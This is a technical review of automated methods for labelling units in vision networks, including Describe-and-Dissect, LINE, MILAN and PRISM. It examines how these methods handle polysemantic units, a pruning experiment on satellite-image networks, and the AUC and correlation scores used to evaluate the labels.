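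The captions for unit 1880 probably left out the lines too, since a caption such as "a field of tall grass" implies lines without mentioning them. Even if GPT had proposed "line patterns", Stable Diffusion might have drawn ruled paper or abstract art, which might not activate a unit that responds to lines in grass and branches. *LINE*, which also tests labels on generated images, reports a similar problem. For abstract labels such as "weighted axis", the requested lighting and camera angle often influenced the images more than the label did.

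The summarizer is the most likely source of the label "patterned items" for unit 193. GPT has to return one label even if the captions have nothing in common, because its instructions offer no way to report that. "Patterned items" would also be a good label for a unit that really responds to patterns, so a reader can't tell from the label whether the unit has one meaning, several or none.

The error in unit 106's label is harder to trace without comparing the five candidate labels. If one of them described the unit better than the chosen label, the error occurred in the ranking step, perhaps because pictures of one clear object activate the unit more reliably than pictures of a loose theme. If all five named the same element, the error occurred before ranking.

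These four units come from the last two of the four blocks that Bai and colleagues studied, so abstract patterns can cause labelling problems in later layers as well as early ones. Because the units are selected examples, they don't show how often this happens.

### How a second meaning disappears

Suppose a unit responds to both dogs and cars, and six of its ten exemplars show dogs while four show cars. The captions might include "a brown dog lying on the grass", "two dogs running on a beach" and "a red car parked on a street".

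"Dogs" fits six of the ten captions, so it meets the instruction given to GPT to cover most of what the captions share. A label that fits all ten, such as "everyday outdoor scenes", has to be so general that it also fits much of the probe dataset. "Dogs and parked cars" would be accurate and short enough, but neither the instructions nor the worked examples suggest listing separate things.

Bai and colleagues point out that a single label can still join several concepts, as in their published labels "animal and human portraits" and "oceanic and celestial scenes". But the concepts in each of these labels are fairly close in subject or appearance, so they don't show that GPT would list two things as different as dogs and cars.

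If no candidate label mentions cars, the ranking step can't add one that does. A picture for the label "everyday outdoor scenes" might happen to include a car and activate the unit strongly, but the program uses that picture only to score that label.

Ranking would probably reject the complete label, "dogs and cars", even if GPT proposed it. Suppose pictures of dogs have a CLIP similarity of 0.8 to the dog exemplars and 0.5 to the car exemplars, and the reverse holds for pictures of cars. Half the pictures for "dogs and cars" show a dog and half show a car.

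| Candidate | Similarity to the six dogs | Similarity to the four cars | Mean over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| cars | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| dogs and cars | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The mean favours the more common subject, so the complete label comes second. The activations also put it at a disadvantage. If dogs activate the unit slightly more than cars, the five best pictures for "dogs and cars" are the only five that show dogs, while the five best for "dogs" come from ten dog pictures. "Dogs" would then usually rank first and score 4 × 0.68 = 2.72, while the complete label would rank second and score 3 × 0.65 = 1.95.

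### Giving a unit several labels

Bai and colleagues also built a version of Describe-and-Dissect that can return more than one label. It keeps the highest-ranked candidates, but if their CLIP similarity exceeds 0.81, it treats them as duplicates and keeps only the top one.

In the paper's examples, the extra labels mostly add detail to one theme. The labels for unit 508 in layer 2 describe polka dots and metal textures, and add that the textures are mainly black and white. The labels for unit 511 in layer 3 describe interior elements, also mostly black and white. Polka dots and metal might be separate meanings, but a unit that detects high-contrast textures could respond to both. Neither example clearly tests whether the labels can capture unrelated meanings.

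The several-label version still chooses its labels from five answers to a request for one shared theme, so they are likely to differ more in wording or detail than in subject. For the dog-and-car unit, the program might return "dogs" and "everyday outdoor scenes". The program would also delete a real second meaning if "dogs" and "cars" scored above the similarity limit.

LINE can find a second meaning more easily because it starts by scoring categories separately instead of looking for a common theme. It measures how strongly photographs from each ImageNet category activate the unit and puts the top few categories on a scoreboard, where dogs and cars could both appear. A language model then proposes further labels, which LINE tests on generated images.

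In one experiment, *LINE* joined each unit's top three labels with "and". The comparison included INVERT, an earlier method that picks concepts from a fixed list and can combine them with logical operators. The table gives averages over six networks. AUC (the same measure as AUROC) here compares pictures generated from the label with ordinary photographs. The correlation comes from the prediction test with SigLIP.

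| Method | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE, one label | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE, three labels | 0.96 | 0.072 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, up to three concepts | 0.88 | 0.051 |

For LINE, the extra labels raised the correlation by about half but barely changed the AUC. On one network, DINOv3, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.92. This is roughly what one would expect if the extra labels add missing meanings, because the images that a narrow label leaves out affect only the correlation.

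But synonyms could produce a similar gain, because several phrases for the same thing may give SigLIP a steadier estimate. The top two labels for one unit, for example, are "airliner" and "airplane". *LINE* acknowledges that the combined labels can consist of synonyms or become too complicated, and keeps the single label as its main method. Comparing the gain for units with similar and dissimilar labels would help separate the two explanations. Joining labels with "and" is also a poor fit for a polysemantic unit, because it prompts the text-to-image model to put all three things in one picture, which can activate the unit even if it responds to only one of them.

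LINE's search for new labels tends to settle on one theme. *LINE* traces the search for a label for one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. Each label's score is the unit's mean activation on generated pictures. At the start, the best labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model then tried "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. Its next seven proposals all concerned weights or bars, and two repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell". Pool tables came up again only in the closing summary, "table-based exercise" (0.66).

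*LINE* acknowledges that the search followed its highest-scoring path and neglected features that might reflect other meanings. Its instructions encourage this, since each proposal must relate to the highest-scoring labels and generalise or combine them. A three-part label for this unit would still include "pool table", but only because ImageNet has a category for it.

### Two meanings or one pattern

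A unit's strong response to pictures generated from two very different labels doesn't prove that it has two meanings. In *LINE*, a ResNet-50 unit has a mean activation of 2.98 on generated pictures of street signs and 2.93 on table lamps. Both are well above 1.82, which only 1 per cent of the dataset's images exceed. A summary label about man-made objects reached 0.27.

This unit looks polysemantic, but it could be responding to a shape that street signs and table lamps share, something broad on top of a thin post. The low score for man-made objects rules out only that vague category. Pictures of parasols, lollipops and mushrooms would be a better test, since they have the shape without being signs or lamps.

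Another ResNet-50 unit responded strongly to peacocks (3.32) and bottle caps (3.03), while the summary "iridescence" reached only 0.88. A peacock's tail and a pile of bottle caps both contain many small round shapes, and CLIP-Dissect labelled the unit "buttons". For a third unit, the top labels were "weimaraner", a breed of grey hunting dog, and "dial telephone". The dogs and telephones share no obvious pattern, so this unit seems more likely to have two unrelated meanings.

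LINE's language model works only from names and scores, so it can find a shared pattern only when the names suggest one. In one example from its instructions, soccer ball, ladybug, dice and dalmatian lead to "polka dots". A language model can make that inference without seeing an image because these things are known for their spots. Inferring circles from "peacock" would be harder, because peacocks are known more for their shimmering colours.

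### Grouping the evidence before labelling it

One way to handle polysemantic units is to sort their exemplars into groups and label each group separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues do this for language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025).

PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1 per cent of a unit's activations, spread evenly over that range. A sentence encoder turns each excerpt into a vector, and k-means clustering sorts the vectors into five groups. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro labels each group from its twenty strongest excerpts, in which the most active words are marked. The average cosine similarity between the five labels indicates how polysemantic the unit is, with low values suggesting several meanings.

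One unit in GPT-2 XL appeared on an earlier list of units that might have a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues tested the labels by having Gemini write ten new texts for each and calculating an AUC against ordinary texts. The table gives the results for sixty GPT-2 XL units, with two controls.

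| Source of the five labels | Best of the five | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Randomly grouped texts | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| PRISM's labels for other units | 0.65 | 0.52 |

GPT-Explain, an earlier method that writes one label per unit, scored 0.64. PRISM scored 0.85, but this counts only the best of its five labels for each unit, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Labels borrowed from other units score 0.65 under the same best-of-five scoring, about the same as GPT-Explain. The average PRISM label does about as well as GPT-Explain's single label.

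PRISM's extra labels seem to contain some information. Excluding the best label for each unit, the other four average about 0.60, compared with 0.49 for the borrowed labels. The extra labels could describe further meanings or repeat the same one in different words.

Results on the other three models were weaker. For features from Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, even the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.54, below the 0.58 of a competing method. In the human check, one co-author labelled the groups for six cases without seeing PRISM's labels, and rated how varied each set was. These ratings correlated strongly with PRISM's automatic measure, but six cases are too few to establish much.

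An image version could group exemplars by CLIP similarity, then caption and summarize each group. For the dog-and-car unit, this should yield "dogs" and "cars", because the summarizer would no longer have to describe only the majority or cover all the exemplars with one label. Each label would need its own ranking step that measures similarity only to the exemplars in its group.

Some work on vision networks groups a unit's images to detect polysemantic units rather than to label them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) splits a unit's example images into two groups and measures how much the groups' combined embeddings differ. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compares clusters of a unit's images with known class labels to quickly find units worth closer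 study.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) skips the clustering and shows a unit's top images to a model that accepts images. The model classifies the unit as responding to one visual feature or to several unrelated ones, then describes the shared feature or explains why there isn't one. The output for a polysemantic unit therefore may not list all its meanings.

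Grouping could make labels for abstract units worse. It would probably put peacocks and bottle caps into separate groups, so the summarizer would never receive them together. In PRISM, if a unit responds to indefinite articles, a sentence encoder may likewise sort its excerpts by subject and hide the grammar they share. A safer design would also propose a label for all the exemplars together and test it on pictures that show the pattern in unrelated objects.

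### MILAN's labels for early units

Some of MILAN's labels for early units show the advantage of not relying on captions. Bai and colleagues used four methods to label the fourteen early ResNet-50 units from their CIFAR-100 experiment. About half of MILAN's labels mention lines, edges or spots, such as "Horizontal lines" and "The edges of things". None of Describe-and-Dissect's labels do, although one mentions "circular objects". The table shows four of the units.

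| Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| green-themed imagery | Neon green | green | veined |
| yellow-themed flora and patterns | Yellow objects | yellow | yellow |
| blue-themed scenes | Blue and red lines | snorkeling | banded |
| animal and human portraits | Brighter areas in objects | wicker | striped |

For the green and yellow units, MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect largely agree. For the blue unit, MILAN's label mentions lines, which matches Network Dissection's "banded", while Describe-and-Dissect's label gives only the colour. For another unit, the labels are "Spots of the color white" from MILAN, "dots" from CLIP-Dissect and "dotted" from Network Dissection, but Describe-and-Dissect's label doesn't mention dots or spots. These units have no official correct labels, but when three methods agree on a pattern, the fourth has probably missed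 it.

The last row is less clear. "Wicker" and "striped" suggest a texture, which "portraits" does not describe, but "Brighter areas in objects" is too vague to be much better. Another of MILAN's labels, "Nothing", is useless, though a person might write it about an almost black image, and one of the fourteen units does seem to respond to darkness.

Bai and colleagues regard MILAN's focus on lower-level concepts as a limitation and say that Describe-and-Dissect captures higher-level ones. But a lower-level label may be more accurate for units in early layers. An early unit is more likely to respond to horizontal lines than to sunsets as such, even though "Sky and sunset scenes" is a more natural phrase than "Horizontal lines".

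MILAN has no clear advantage on polysemantic units. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues show a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's label leaves out the cupcakes. The people who annotated its training data could list several things, but MILAN's labels are so short that they can easily omit a second meaning. MILAN also sometimes describes what surrounds the highlighted region instead of the region itself, much as Describe-and-Dissect added "resting" to the label for animal ears.

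### A test with known meanings

None of these experiments scores labels on units with several known meanings, so they don't measure how often a pipeline finds a unit's second meaning. Researchers could build such units by adding the activations of two units in a network's final layer, such as those for "school bus" and the dog breed "Pembroke". Changing the weight of each activation would change how many exemplars show buses and how many show dogs.

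A researcher could then see whether the second meaning disappears from the label when four of the ten exemplars show it, or only when one does. The researcher could also use the same units to compare one label for all the exemplars with separate labels for each group. For abstract patterns, the researcher could use the fifteen documented high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 as known cases to test whether grouping the exemplars hides a pattern they share.

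## Labels for networks trained on satellite images

Bai and colleagues also used Describe-and-Dissect's labels to choose which units to remove from two networks that recognise land cover in satellite images. Removing a unit usually means setting its output to zero. If the labels reflect what units do, removing units by label should affect the network differently from removing them at random.

### Removing units with one-off labels

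The first network, Tile2Vec, is a modified ResNet-18 trained on US aerial photographs without land-cover categories. It learned to give neighbouring tiles of land similar embeddings and distant tiles different ones. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then uses a tile's embedding to assign it to one of 27 land-cover categories.

Bai and colleagues grouped two units if the average CLIP similarity between one unit's candidate labels and the other's was at least 0.8. In layer 2, large groups tended to have clear labels, while small groups tended to have vague or irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore treated units without a group as uninterpretable and removed them, one layer at a time.

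A unit can also lack a group because it responds to something rare. Water and wetlands make up about 0.275 per cent of the photographs, and no group in layer 2 had a water label. A single unit for water would count as uninterpretable, and removing it would barely change average accuracy.

Bai and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with a new random forest trained after removing the units and once with the original one. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The full network scores 71.63. With every unit removed, the classifier always predicts "tomatoes", the most common category, and scores 35.96.

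| Layer | Units removed by label | Retrained, by label | Retrained, at random | Fixed, by label | Fixed, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 71.07 | 69.3 | 51.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 71.54 | 68.96 | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 71.75 | 70.13 | 70.5 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 59% (51% with fixed classifier) | 72.04 | 69.95 | 56.0 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 56% (57% with fixed classifier) | 71.76 | 70.99 | 60.5 | 56.0 |

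Retraining the classifier tests whether the remaining units still carry enough information to tell land covers apart. Suppose two units respond to rows of crops and the original classifier relies on only one of them. If that unit is removed, a new classifier can use the other, so accuracy stays the same even though the original classifier needed the removed unit.

Keeping the classifier fixed tests how much the existing system depends on the removed units, but it also adds a source of error. Each tree compares embedding values with fixed thresholds. Removing units from an early layer changes the values that later layers produce, so a tree can take the wrong branch even if the new embedding still distinguishes a forest from a field.

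Bai and colleagues conclude from the retrained results that many units do not contribute to the classification. The fixed results contradict this for most layers. Removing 23 per cent of layer 1's units by label lowers performance by more than 20 percentage points, so the original system did use those units. The loss is small only in layer 3, at 1.1 points compared with 5.0 for random removal. The retrained test is also easy to pass, because even removing a random half of layer 2's units lowers performance by less than 3 points.

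Label-based removal did less harm than random removal in all ten comparisons, which suggests that the labels contain some information about the units' importance. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because each comparison has a single figure for random removal and no measure of spread. If layer 1 has the usual 64 channels, 23 per cent is about 15 units, and removing a different random set of 15 might give a different result.

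The advantage might also come from units that are barely active. Such a unit would have almost arbitrary exemplars and therefore an unusual label, and removing it would do little harm. Removing the least active units as another control would show whether the labels provide useful information beyond the activations.

Even a clear advantage would not show that the labels are correct, because the grouping compares labels only with each other. If twenty units responded to bare soil and all got the label "beige fabric", they would still form a group and stay in the network.

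### "Fishing", "pink" and "purple"

The second network is a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten categories such as forest, highway and river. Bai and colleagues found the most common words in the labels of its layer 4 units and removed the units whose labels contained them. The table gives the share of units removed and the accuracy, both in per cent.

| Labels of removed units | Share of layer 4 | Annual crops | Highway | River | Permanent crops | Six other categories | Average |
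|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 95.00 | 96.00 | 92.80 | 90.80 | 91.50 to 98.67 | 95.26 |
| "fishing" | 41.65 | 95.00 | 96.00 | 92.80 | 90.80 | 91.50 to 98.67 | 95.26 |
| "pink" or "purple" | 29.74 | 88.33 | 62.00 | 76.00 | 18.80 | 0 | 24.33 |

They conclude that the "fishing" units are irrelevant to the task. They also regard pink and purple as spurious concepts that seem unrelated to land cover but correlate with the six categories that fell to zero.

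In the "fishing" result, setting 853 units to zero, or 41.65 per cent of layer 4's 2,048 channels, left accuracy identical in all ten categories. The reported percentages fit a test set of 2,700 images, and removing units with even a slight influence would probably have changed the answer for a few borderline ones. The most likely explanation is that these units were already inactive on EuroSAT images. Counting their nonzero activations would confirm or rule this out.

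Inactive units would also help explain the label "fishing". The probe dataset for this network combined EuroSAT with the everyday photographs in ImageNet and Broden. Units that were inactive on satellite images could have responded to photographs of people fishing. If they were inactive on every image, all the images would tie, and their order in the dataset might determine the exemplars. ImageNet's first category is the tench, a freshwater fish often photographed in the hands of the person who caught it. Hundreds of inactive units could then have received the same fish photographs and the same label. This is speculation, but under either explanation the label does not describe anything the network uses to recognise land cover.

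The "pink" and "purple" result was not compared with removing random units, as the Tile2Vec results were. The 29.74 per cent amounts to 609 units, or about half of the remaining 1,195 if the 853 "fishing" units were inactive. Removing any half of the working units might have caused a similar collapse, especially since the classifier seems, judging by the zeros, to have stayed fixed.

The differences between categories are also hard to interpret. Random guessing among ten categories would get about 10 per cent right in each, so a score of zero in six means the network had almost stopped predicting those categories. It probably assigned most images to the other four, much as the fully pruned Tile2Vec always predicted "tomatoes". Annual crops may have kept 88 per cent because the damaged network often predicted "annual crops", rather than because the category depended less on colour. A count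 of the wrong predictions would show whether it did.

Calling the colours spurious requires another kind of evidence. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a clear case of a spurious cue. A network has to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but every patient with one in its training data also has a chest drain. The network can detect the drain instead, and will then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has not been treated yet. Bai and colleagues did not test images in which the colours differ from those usual for the land cover. They showed that the network depends on these units, and it was right 95 per cent of the time with them. Colour can be a sound cue for water, soil and crops. Changing the tint of the test images, or using images from another season, would test whether relying on colour is a mistake.

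The colour words may come from BLIP, the captioner. One of the example captions in GPT's instructions is "a purple background with a very soft texture". BLIP might well describe a satellite image of a field in a similar way, because the field has no obvious object to name. A unit that responds to land texture could then get a label about colour. This too is an inference, since Bai and colleagues did not measure how accurately BLIP captions satellite images.

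### Captioners for aerial images

In *SatBLIP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training on everyday photographs limits BLIP and CLIP on satellite images. They had GPT-4o describe satellite images of houses and their surroundings, then trained BLIP further on those descriptions. In their examples, the retrained model avoids errors made by LLaVA, a general model that described a paved road as dirt and called a house "old" without visual evidence. They support the comparison only with examples, and their model may have learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

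More recent general models seem to need less extra training to caption aerial images. *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with models trained further for this task. Graduate researchers in remote sensing ranked captions without knowing which model wrote them, and a model without the extra training won 291 of 346 judgments.

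This weakens the case for a specialised captioner, but it doesn't show that BLIP's captions in Describe-and-Dissect are adequate. The judges favoured completeness and detail, and much of that detail would be lost when GPT shortens the captions. Chen and colleagues also told their own general captioner, Qwen3-VL, that the picture was a remote sensing image and asked it for colours, materials, shapes and positions, whereas BLIP received only the picture. They add that general models are not yet precise enough for expert work.

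The ranking step has a similar problem, because Stable Diffusion may well draw a field seen from the ground when given only the label "green farmland". A unit's response to that image is weak evidence of how it responds to farmland seen from above. When Chen and colleagues used a text-to-image model to recreate aerial images from captions, they put each caption inside a request for a vertical satellite view.

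Colours need particular care because satellite images often show light that people cannot see. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) prepared images for a vision-language model by combining near-infrared, green and short-wave infrared light, which changes the colour plants appear. A captioner could correctly describe a forest in such an image as pink, even though the forest itself is not pink.

Some units may respond to a property that no caption of the image would mention. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) describes a feature of a location encoder, a network that turns coordinates into an embedding. The feature's exemplars show both farmland and desert, specifically in the Middle East and the Horn of Africa. A summarizer given only the captions would probably treat farmland and desert as two unrelated meanings, or label the feature "dry landscapes", because the captions would not include the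 location.

### Summarizers and specialised vocabulary

For Tile2Vec, Bai and colleagues gave GPT an extra instruction when sorting units into broad land-cover types: to produce a label related to landscapes or satellite imagery, with a focus on colours, textures and patterns. The instruction, which ended "Be confident and do not be vague", may help GPT interpret odd captions, but it also means that a label mentioning a landscape is weak evidence that the unit responds to one.

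The same vocabulary problem arises when labelling medical networks. In the earlier X-ray comparison, replacing a general captioner with a medical one put many more correct descriptions on the list of candidates. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) labelled 64 sparse-autoencoder features from a network for skin lesions in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*. The general models they had used for everyday photographs tended to produce "generic, non-medical labels", so they switched to GPT 5.2. They also had no suitable text-to-image model for skin lesions, so they could not test the labels on generated images.

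The researchers added GPT's labels to a list of eight diagnoses and compared five ways of choosing a label from the expanded list. When GPT worked from exemplars alone, the prediction-test correlation was higher than with the diagnoses alone for three methods and lower for the other two. When GPT also received similar images that activated the feature only weakly, the correlation was higher for all five, and the best method reached 0.25. The gains for individual methods are uncertain because there were only 64 features.

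One feature shows why the weakly activating images help. Its exemplars were close-ups taken with a particular imaging technique, and several methods produced the label "trichoscopic close-up". The weakly activating images used the same technique, so the technique could not explain the feature's response. Bouanani and colleagues' method, which included those images, produced "longitudinal nail streaks". In a satellite dataset, "aerial view" would likewise fit every exemplar, so a summarizer without comparison images could easily produce that label.

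A specialised model can also produce labels that sound more exact than they are. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) used the medical model MedGemma to label units in a chest X-ray network and in a sparse autoencoder trained on it. MedGemma was then tested on picking out the images that matched each label from an equal mix of images that did and did not activate the unit. For the autoencoder, 21 different labels reached an accuracy of about 70 per cent or more, compared with two for the original units.

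Accuracy fell when Renzulli and colleagues shuffled the labels among units, so the labels carry information. But the autoencoder has sixteen times as many units as the original layer, which gives it more chances to produce a good label. Two of the 21 labels, "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema", describe the same findings. MedGemma both wrote and checked the labels, so it could make the same mistake twice. Renzulli and colleagues consider review by medical experts necessary.

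### Checking labels against maps

Labels for satellite images can often be checked against maps of what is on the ground, whereas everyday photographs usually have no such record. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) write that labelling features with language models is not yet established for Earth observation. They instead test whether a feature's activation separates the pixels that a map assigns to a category, such as cropland, from other pixels.

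For one set of embeddings, 88 per cent of the features matched at most one of 20 groups of mapped concepts, and most matched none. An autoencoder with a frozen, random set of feature directions gave a similar result, so Benson and colleagues attribute it to sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, rather than to anything the autoencoder learned, such as features with a single meaning.

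Bai and colleagues could have run a similar check on Tile2Vec, because its aerial photographs come with crop maps. A unit labelled "forest" should be more active on tiles mapped as forest. This check cannot confirm labels for things nobody has mapped, but it could have shown how many of the ordinary land-cover labels were right before anyone removed units based on them.

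## The 2026 retest of Describe-and-Dissect by the authors of LINE

In *LINE*, Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four labelling methods on six networks, and Describe-and-Dissect came last. Its labels had an average AUC of 0.76 on generated images, against 0.82 for INVERT, 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.95 for their own method, LINE, which doesn't use a captioner. Describe-and-Dissect had beaten CLIP-Dissect in Bai and colleagues' crowd study. The ranking changes with the kind of network and the measure, so these averages alone are not strong evidence against captioning.

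### Labelling a unit without captions

LINE's scoreboard starts with ten ImageNet categories. Five are the categories that activate the unit most, based on fifty photographs of each, and five are chosen at random for variety. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of each category, and the category's score is the unit's mean activation on those images.

In each of ten rounds, the language model Llama 3.1 8B receives the scoreboard and a list of its earlier proposals, which it may not repeat. It writes a few sentences of reasoning and proposes one new concept of up to three words. Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of the concept with varied lighting and camera angles, and the unit's mean activation on them becomes the concept's score on the scoreboard. After the tenth round, Llama receives the three best concepts and proposes a summary of what they share, which the program tests the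 same way. The highest-scoring concept becomes the label.

In the search that changed one ResNet-50 unit's label from "pool table" to "weightlifting", Llama first proposed "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard. "Flat surface" scored badly and Llama could not propose it again, so it proposed weights as another link between pool tables, dumbbells and barbells.

Llama's reasoning for the last summary, "table-based exercise", was that weightlifting and pool both involve physical activity with a table. Weightlifting doesn't need a table, but the phrase scored too low to affect the final label.

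Because Llama receives only concept names and scores, it can miss even a shared colour. For one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, LINE's two best concepts were "cab" and "rapeseed". CLIP-Dissect labelled the same unit "yellow", which fits both taxis and rapeseed fields. A captioner might well have mentioned the taxi's colour, which Llama could only infer from the word "cab".

On average, LINE labelled three quarters of the units with the name of an ImageNet category they had kept, and the rest with a concept that Llama proposed. Labelling a unit of the Places365 ResNet-50 took an average of 411 seconds on a recent data-centre processor, about ten times as long as Bai and colleagues reported for Describe-and-Dissect on an older one. In a separate measurement, generating the images took 88 per cent of the time.

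### How CoSy scores a label

The AUC figures come from CoSy, a benchmark by Kopf and colleagues. For each label, Stable Diffusion XL generates fifty pictures from a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]". The benchmark runs these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the network. The control set is usually the validation images from the network's training dataset. CoSy compares the unit's activations on the generated pictures, A₁, with those on the control photographs, A₀.

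The first score is AUC, here the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD, which divides the gap between the two means by the standard deviation of the control activations:

MAD = (mean(A₁) − mean(A₀)) / s(A₀).

Suppose the control photographs have a mean activation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and only 1 per cent of them exceed 1.2. Pictures of dumbbells all give about 1.3, and pictures of weightlifting all give about 2.1. Both labels have an AUC of at least 0.99, but their MADs are 2 and 4. AUC is therefore little help in choosing between two good candidates, which is one reason LINE ranks its concepts by mean activation.

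Kopf and colleagues checked the benchmark on final-layer units from four networks, whose correct labels are the category names. Correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and random category names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Generated images activated these units slightly more than photographs of the same category. Sen Sarma and colleagues found the reverse in a hidden layer, so the effect of generated images may depend on the layer or the image generator.

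The benchmark can still give a low score to a label that is probably right. For another unit in the Places365 ResNet-18, LINE gave the label "swim suit", CLIP-Dissect "swimwear" and INVERT "swimsuit". Their AUCs were 0.42, 0.29 and 0.50, no better than chance. Yet LINE's own pictures of a swim suit had produced a mean activation of 5.52 in the unit, about twice the level that only 1 per cent of photographs exceed. The most likely explanation is a problem with the benchmark's pictures.

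### The AUC results by network

Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled 100 units in a late layer of each network. They ran Describe-and-Dissect with GPT-3.5 Turbo, as in the original experiments, so their retest avoids the doubt raised by the use of Llama 3.1 in the earlier human retest.

| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
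| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| DINOv3, private dataset | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Average of the four ResNets | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Average of all six | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The last two networks are vision transformers, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in the code that Describe-and-Dissect uses to crop images for such networks. Its scores on those two therefore come from a broken version of the program. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect is almost level with INVERT on AUC and ahead of it on MAD, with 2.82 against 2.22.

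The bug probably accounts for only a small part of the low overall average, because the other methods also did worse on the transformers. From the convolutional networks to the transformers, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC fell by 0.14 and Describe-and-Dissect's by 0.20. If Describe-and-Dissect's had also fallen by 0.14, its overall average would have been about 0.78 instead of 0.76. Zaigrajew and colleagues also doubt that fixing the bug would close the gap to LINE, and the results on the convolutional networks support that view.

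### The correlation test

The second test uses no generated images. It is the automated prediction test with SigLIP, run on validation photographs.

The published table gives the correlations in tenths, so an entry of 0.47 means 0.047. An entry of 1.11 elsewhere in *LINE* confirms this, since no correlation can exceed 1. The table below gives the actual correlations.

| Network and training data | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
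|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.057 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 |
| DINOv3, private dataset | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Average of the four ResNets | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
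| Published average of all six | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

INVERT's published average seems to be a mistake, because its six scores average 0.030.

Describe-and-Dissect scores highest on both Places365 networks and averages about the same as LINE on the convolutional networks. LINE's overall lead therefore comes from the two transformers, where the bug affected Describe-and-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect, which had the second-highest AUC, has little more than half the correlation of Describe-and-Dissect on the convolutional networks.

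Zaigrajew and colleagues tested whether the differences in AUC and MAD were statistically significant, but did not test the differences in correlation. Judging from the published spreads, Describe-and-Dissect leads LINE by about 2.7 standard errors on the Places365 ResNet-50 and 1.6 on the ResNet-18. The first lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the second could be.

One possible reason for these leads is that LINE starts from ImageNet's categories, most of which are objects, while Places365 networks learn to recognise scenes. For one unit in the Places365 ResNet-50, LINE's label was "miniskirt", narrowly ahead of "washbasin". CLIP-Dissect's label, "bathroom", had a higher AUC, 0.97 against 0.88. A captioner shown a photograph of a bathroom can name the room directly, but LINE could produce that label only if Llama generated it from the objects on the scoreboard.

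All the correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.047, LINE's average, means that a linear prediction explains about 0.2 per cent (0.047 squared) of the variation in activation. A label can therefore have an AUC of 0.95 and still predict almost nothing about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs.

The set-up may be part of the reason. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* also used SigLIP, and for the last block of ResNet-50 it reported correlations of 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.153 for Describe-and-Dissect. In the new test on the ImageNet ResNet-50, both correlations are much lower, at 0.033 and 0.066, and the order is reversed. The two studies sampled different units and used different language models in Describe-and-Dissect, and they may have scaled SigLIP's output differently. Neither ranking is secure while the discrepancy remains unexplained.

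### Why AUC favours narrow labels

Oikarinen and colleagues' extra-labels test marks random extra images as fitting. They also devised a missing-labels test to catch measures that accept labels that are too narrow. It marks a random half of the images that fit a correct label as not fitting. To pass, a measure must then give a lower score for more than 90 per cent of units.

| Measure | Units whose score fell with labels missing | Units whose score fell with extra labels |
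|---|---|---|
| AUC, as CoSy uses it | 53% | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% |
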